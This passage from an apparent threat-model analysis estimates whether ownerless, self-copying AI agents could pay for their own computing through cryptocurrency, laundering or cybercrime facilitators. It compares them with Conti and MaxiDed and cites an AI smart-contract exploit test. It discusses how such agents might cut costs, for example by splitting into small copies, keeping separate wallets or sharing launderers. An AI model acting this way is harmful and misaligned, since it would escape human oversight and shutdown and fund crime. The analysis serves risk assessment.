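A 50% premium has a precedent. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues found in *Platforms in Everything* that MaxiDed, the hosting company that ignored complaints, charged 40% to 54% more for servers where it allowed abuse than for technically similar ones. At those premiums, the estimated ratio in the third case would be between 2.25 and 2.48. But MaxiDed's customers were paying for permission to send spam or run phishing sites, which an agent that only runs a model doesn't need.

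The third case may also count the same problem twice. If laundering gives the money an apparent legal origin, a facilitator may be able to spend it at ordinary prices. If a seller accepts dirty money at a 50% premium, the agent doesn't need to launder it. With the round values, the agent needs a ratio of 1.59 if it pays only for laundering and 1.76 if it pays only the premium. It needs 2.38 only if it has to pay both, for example because its money is clean but it still has no name to put on an account.

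### Why the starting margin decides the matter

If two agents each earn $100, and the first spends $90 on computing while the second spends $10, their profits before fees are $10 and $90. An 8% conversion fee costs each agent $8, which reduces those profits to $2 and $82. A 26% fee leaves the first agent with a $16 loss and the second with a $64 profit.

An agent with revenue R and costs C before the fee has a profit margin of μ = (R − C) / R. A fee that takes a share f of revenue takes a share f / μ of profit, so the 8% fee takes 80% of the first agent's profit but only 9% of the second's.

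A premium on computing affects the two agents even more unequally, because the first also buys more computing. A 10% premium costs the first agent $9, or 90% of its profit, and the second $1, or about 1% of its profit.

The agents in the earlier examples had weekly revenue of $200 and $2,000, with the same $168 of computing costs. Their ratios of revenue to computing costs are 1.19 and 11.9. With the round values and no fixed costs, their weekly net incomes would be:

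| Case | Agent with $200 of revenue | Agent with $2,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No extra costs | $32 | $1,832 |
| Cryptocurrency only | $26 | $1,772 |
| Ordinary laundering | −$10 | $1,563 |
| Cybercrime prices | −$126 | $1,006 |

The less profitable agent survives only if it stays entirely within cryptocurrency. The more profitable one survives in every case, but cybercrime prices cut its surplus by 45%, so it would take longer to save for a copy. In the earlier population model, each copy started two new ones a month, and others shut copies down at a rate of one per copy per month. If money were all that limited copying, a 45% cut would reduce the number of new copies each one started from 2 to 1.1 a month. The chance that a group starting with one copy would eventually die out would rise from 50% to 91%, even though every copy still made a profit.

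High margins may also be hard to keep. Owned agents can sell the same work without paying these costs, and competition between them could push prices down towams what they pay for computing. If revenue fell to 1.2 times computing costs, an owned agent would still make money, but an ownerless agent that needed 1.26 times to break even would not. Ownerless agents would then have to find work that owned agents can't do or that their owners won't allow, some of which is illegal.

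### Fixed costs and small agents

Fixed costs add F / C to the top of the break-even formula:

R / C = (1 + p + F / C) / ((1 − b)(1 − f))

This term matters more when an agent spends less on computing. The table uses the round values for ordinary laundering and a $140 package of accounts.

| Weekly computing costs | Ratio if the package lasts a year | Ratio if it lasts four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $16.80 | 1.44 | 3.64 |
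| $168 | 1.28 | 1.50 |
| $1,680 | 1.26 | 1.28 |

An agent that spends $16.80 a week and replaces its accounts every four weeks needs a higher ratio than a larger agent paying cybercrime prices. The smaller agent's accounts cost about twice as much as its computing.

The right-hand column is optimistic, because frequent closures raise b as well as F. If accounts last four weeks on average, platforms close about a quarter of them each week. To limit its losses to 5% of income, the agent could hold only about a day and a half's income in each account, which is impossible on a platform that holds payments for 21 days.

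Some conversion costs are fixed as well. Trusts and offshore companies can cost thousands of dollars in registration and advisers' fees. Ferwerda's example is a cash business set up to launder money, which has costs that don't depend on how much passes through it.

Suppose a launderer charges at least $100 per transfer. An agent that converts $200 every week loses half of it. If it converts $2,000 every ten weeks instead, it loses only 5%, but it needs $1,680 in reserve to pay for computing in the meantime. It also holds five weeks' income on average. If that money sits in a wallet with a 1% monthly chance of a freeze, the added expected loss is about 1%. If it sits in accounts that platforms close at a rate of 20% a month, the added loss is about 23%, which cancels much of the saving.

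### Do the costs fall as an agent grows?

Fixed costs take a smaller share of a larger agent's income, but conversion fees may not. Ferwerda notes that launderers mostly charge a percentage of the money instead of a set price. Percentage fees would make sense if launderers' costs rose in proportion to the amount, and some do, such as the expected loss if the authorities recover the money. But Ferwerda expects the risk of detection to depend mainly on other factors above a certain amount, and suspects that launderers often charge percentages because they are convenient.

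If that is right, launderers charge large customers more than it costs to serve them, so a large agent would have room to bargain. But it would need a second launderer to turn to, and local monopolies make one hard to find. The price may instead fall over time, once a customer can threaten to expose a launderer who has a respectable job. In some of the cases Ferwerda cites, the launderer doesn't appear to have been paid at all.

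The compute premium, by contrast, probably rises as an agent grows. It is near zero for a few dollars of model requests and may reach 67% for a year's use of dozens of GPUs, so growth could add more to an agent's computing costs than it saves on accounts. An agent could avoid large orders by growing through small copies that each rent their own GPU.

Many copies of an agent could share one facilitator. Matthew Knoot, who hosted laptops for North Korean workers, received about $267 a week. Nine agents splitting that fee would each pay about $30 of a $32 weekly surplus, while 100 agents would each pay $2.67. Launderers already handle far larger sums. Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion through nearly 1,800 wallets in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). That averages about $9 million per wallet, as much as 860 agents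 with $200 of weekly revenue would earn in a year.

A group of copies might also get better terms than a single agent. In the earlier model of trust, an agent with a 20% chance of disappearing before its next transfer has to offer a launderer a 20% fee. A group that replaces its lost copies might have only a 2% chance of disappearing, so a 2% fee could be enough. The launderer would have to believe that the copies were one lasting customer, and a single arrest or investigation could still end the whole group.

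Copies that share an account also lose their money together. If platforms close 20% of accounts a month, 100 copies with separate accounts lose about 20 accounts in a typical month, and the other 80 copies can pay for replacements. If all 100 use one account, they lose nothing in most months, but when the platform closes that account, every copy loses its balance at once. The average loss is the same, but only the copies with separate accounts are likely to have money left to recover with.

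Qu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in copies that share a wallet with their developer, who can stop them all by withdrawing the funds. If each copy keeps its own wallet and shares only the facilitator, a dishonest facilitator can take only the money in transit.

### Accounts from real criminal businesses

Nobody has published the accounts of an ownerless agent, but researchers have reconstructed those of a few criminal businesses. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) used leaked chat messages and Bitcoin records to study Conti, a large ransomware group. They traced $77.9 million of income and $31.2 million of expenses, so income was about 2.5 times expenses. At that ratio, Conti could barely have survived the third case.

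The true ratio is uncertain, partly because the $77.9 million includes the share that Conti gave its affiliates, the hackers who carried out many of the attacks. Gray and colleagues could see how 17 of the known Conti payments were divided, and in nine of them the core group kept 20%. If it had kept 20% of the full amount, its income would have been $15.6 million, half of its expenses. But the traced payments are incomplete, since Chainalysis identified $180 million of proceeds in 2021 alone.

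Conti also had different expenses. At least 70% went to wages, which a compute premium would not affect. The third case's conversion fee and losses alone would have cut Conti's $46.7 million surplus to about $17.8 million.

An AI agent would replace much of that payroll with computing. One Conti manager listed a team of about 81 people with a monthly budget of $146,294, or about $1,800 per person. An agent that ran continuously at a dollar an hour would cost about $730 a month. If it could do the same work, its ratio of revenue to costs would be much higher than Conti's, and it could pay higher fees and still make a profit.

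Conti's members seem to have moved some of their money without paying cybercrime prices. Gray and colleagues found that wallets in the leaked messages had sent $4.3 million to Gemini and $2.9 million to Binance, two exchanges that check identity. They concluded that some members may have hidden their funds but that the group did not do so systematically. A member with a passport could open an account at such an exchange, but an ownerless agent would have to pay someone else to do it.

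MaxiDed was a criminal business with a thin margin. Noroozian and colleagues put its revenue at $3.4 million over seven years and its profit at significantly less than $280,000. Its revenue was at most about 1.09 times its costs, so it would not have survived the second case. A 9% rise in costs would have erased the profit. MaxiDed was a registered company, so it earned this little even with legal identity. Its customers had to pay in advance and got no refund if a server was shut down. Most limited this risk by renting for short periods, and an agent could do the same.

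Illegal online pharmacies that advertised through spam did somewhat better. In the late 2000s, the successful ones typically kept 10% to 20% of their revenue after spending about 10% on card processing.

The closest figures for an AI agent come from a late-2025 test in which Anthropic had AI agents search for unknown flaws in smart contracts. The agents found two flaws that would have let a thief take $3,694. OpenAI's GPT-5 found them at a cost of $3,476 in model requests, which would have left a profit of $218. An agent that spent the stolen cryptocurrency directly would have kept about half of that profit. Selling it at the 10% discount typical of tainted cryptocurrency would have produced a loss.

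That ratio is out of date. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it evaluated on an updated version of its smart-contract benchmark. Better models should find more flaws per dollar, although defenders can use them too. The benchmark results aren't enough to calculate a margin. In the 2025 version, ten models together exploited 207 of 405 contracts for a simulated $550.1 million, but all 405 were already known to have flaws. A real thief would also pay to search contracts that have no flaws.

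### Which inputs matter most

In the ordinary laundering case, adding one percentage point to b, f or p raises the break-even ratio by 0.011 to 0.014. Because these effects are so similar, the importance of each input depends mainly on how widely it could vary. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from the round values, for an agent that spends $168 a week on computing.

| Input | Range | Break-even ratio |
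|---|---|---|
| Conversion fee (f) | 0% to 26% | 1.16 to 1.56 |
| Income lost (b) | 0.3% to 16% | 1.20 to 1.42 |
| Income lost (b), with payments held for 180 days | 73% | about 4.4 |
| Compute premium (p), one GPU | −4% to 23% | 1.10 to 1.41 |
| Compute premium (p), dozens of GPUs for a year | 67% | 1.91 |
| Fixed costs (F) | $0 to $35 a week | 1.26 to 1.50 |

Of the four costs, the conversion fee shrinks a small agent's net margin the most in ordinary conditions. Long payment holds are far worse, but an agent can avoid the platforms that impose them if it can find customers elsewhere.

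The share of income lost is the least certain estimate. The estimate of conversion fees draws on 88 court cases, and list prices narrow the range for the compute premium. But no published study measures how often platforms close accounts used by someone other than the holder, so the 20% monthly rate is an assumption. With half a month's income in each account, a 5% closure rate would lower the ordinary-case ratio to 1.23, and a 50% rate would raise it to 1.59.

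An agent's own ratio of revenue to computing costs matters more than any of these inputs. It differs tenfold between the two example agents. If an agent pays c for each attempt at a job, succeeds in a share s of attempts and earns v for each success, then

R / C = s × v / c

Doubling the success rate or halving the price of computing doubles this ratio. Either change would offset almost all of the difference between the cryptocurrency and cybercrime cases if the price of the work stayed the same.

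Agents have had very low success rates in some kinds of work. Qu and colleagues cite a test, published in October 2025, in which the agent they single out completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. At that rate, it would pay for 40 attempts for each fee it earned. Models have improved greatly since then, but Qu and colleagues also noted that no comprehensive benchmark measured revenue and running costs together.
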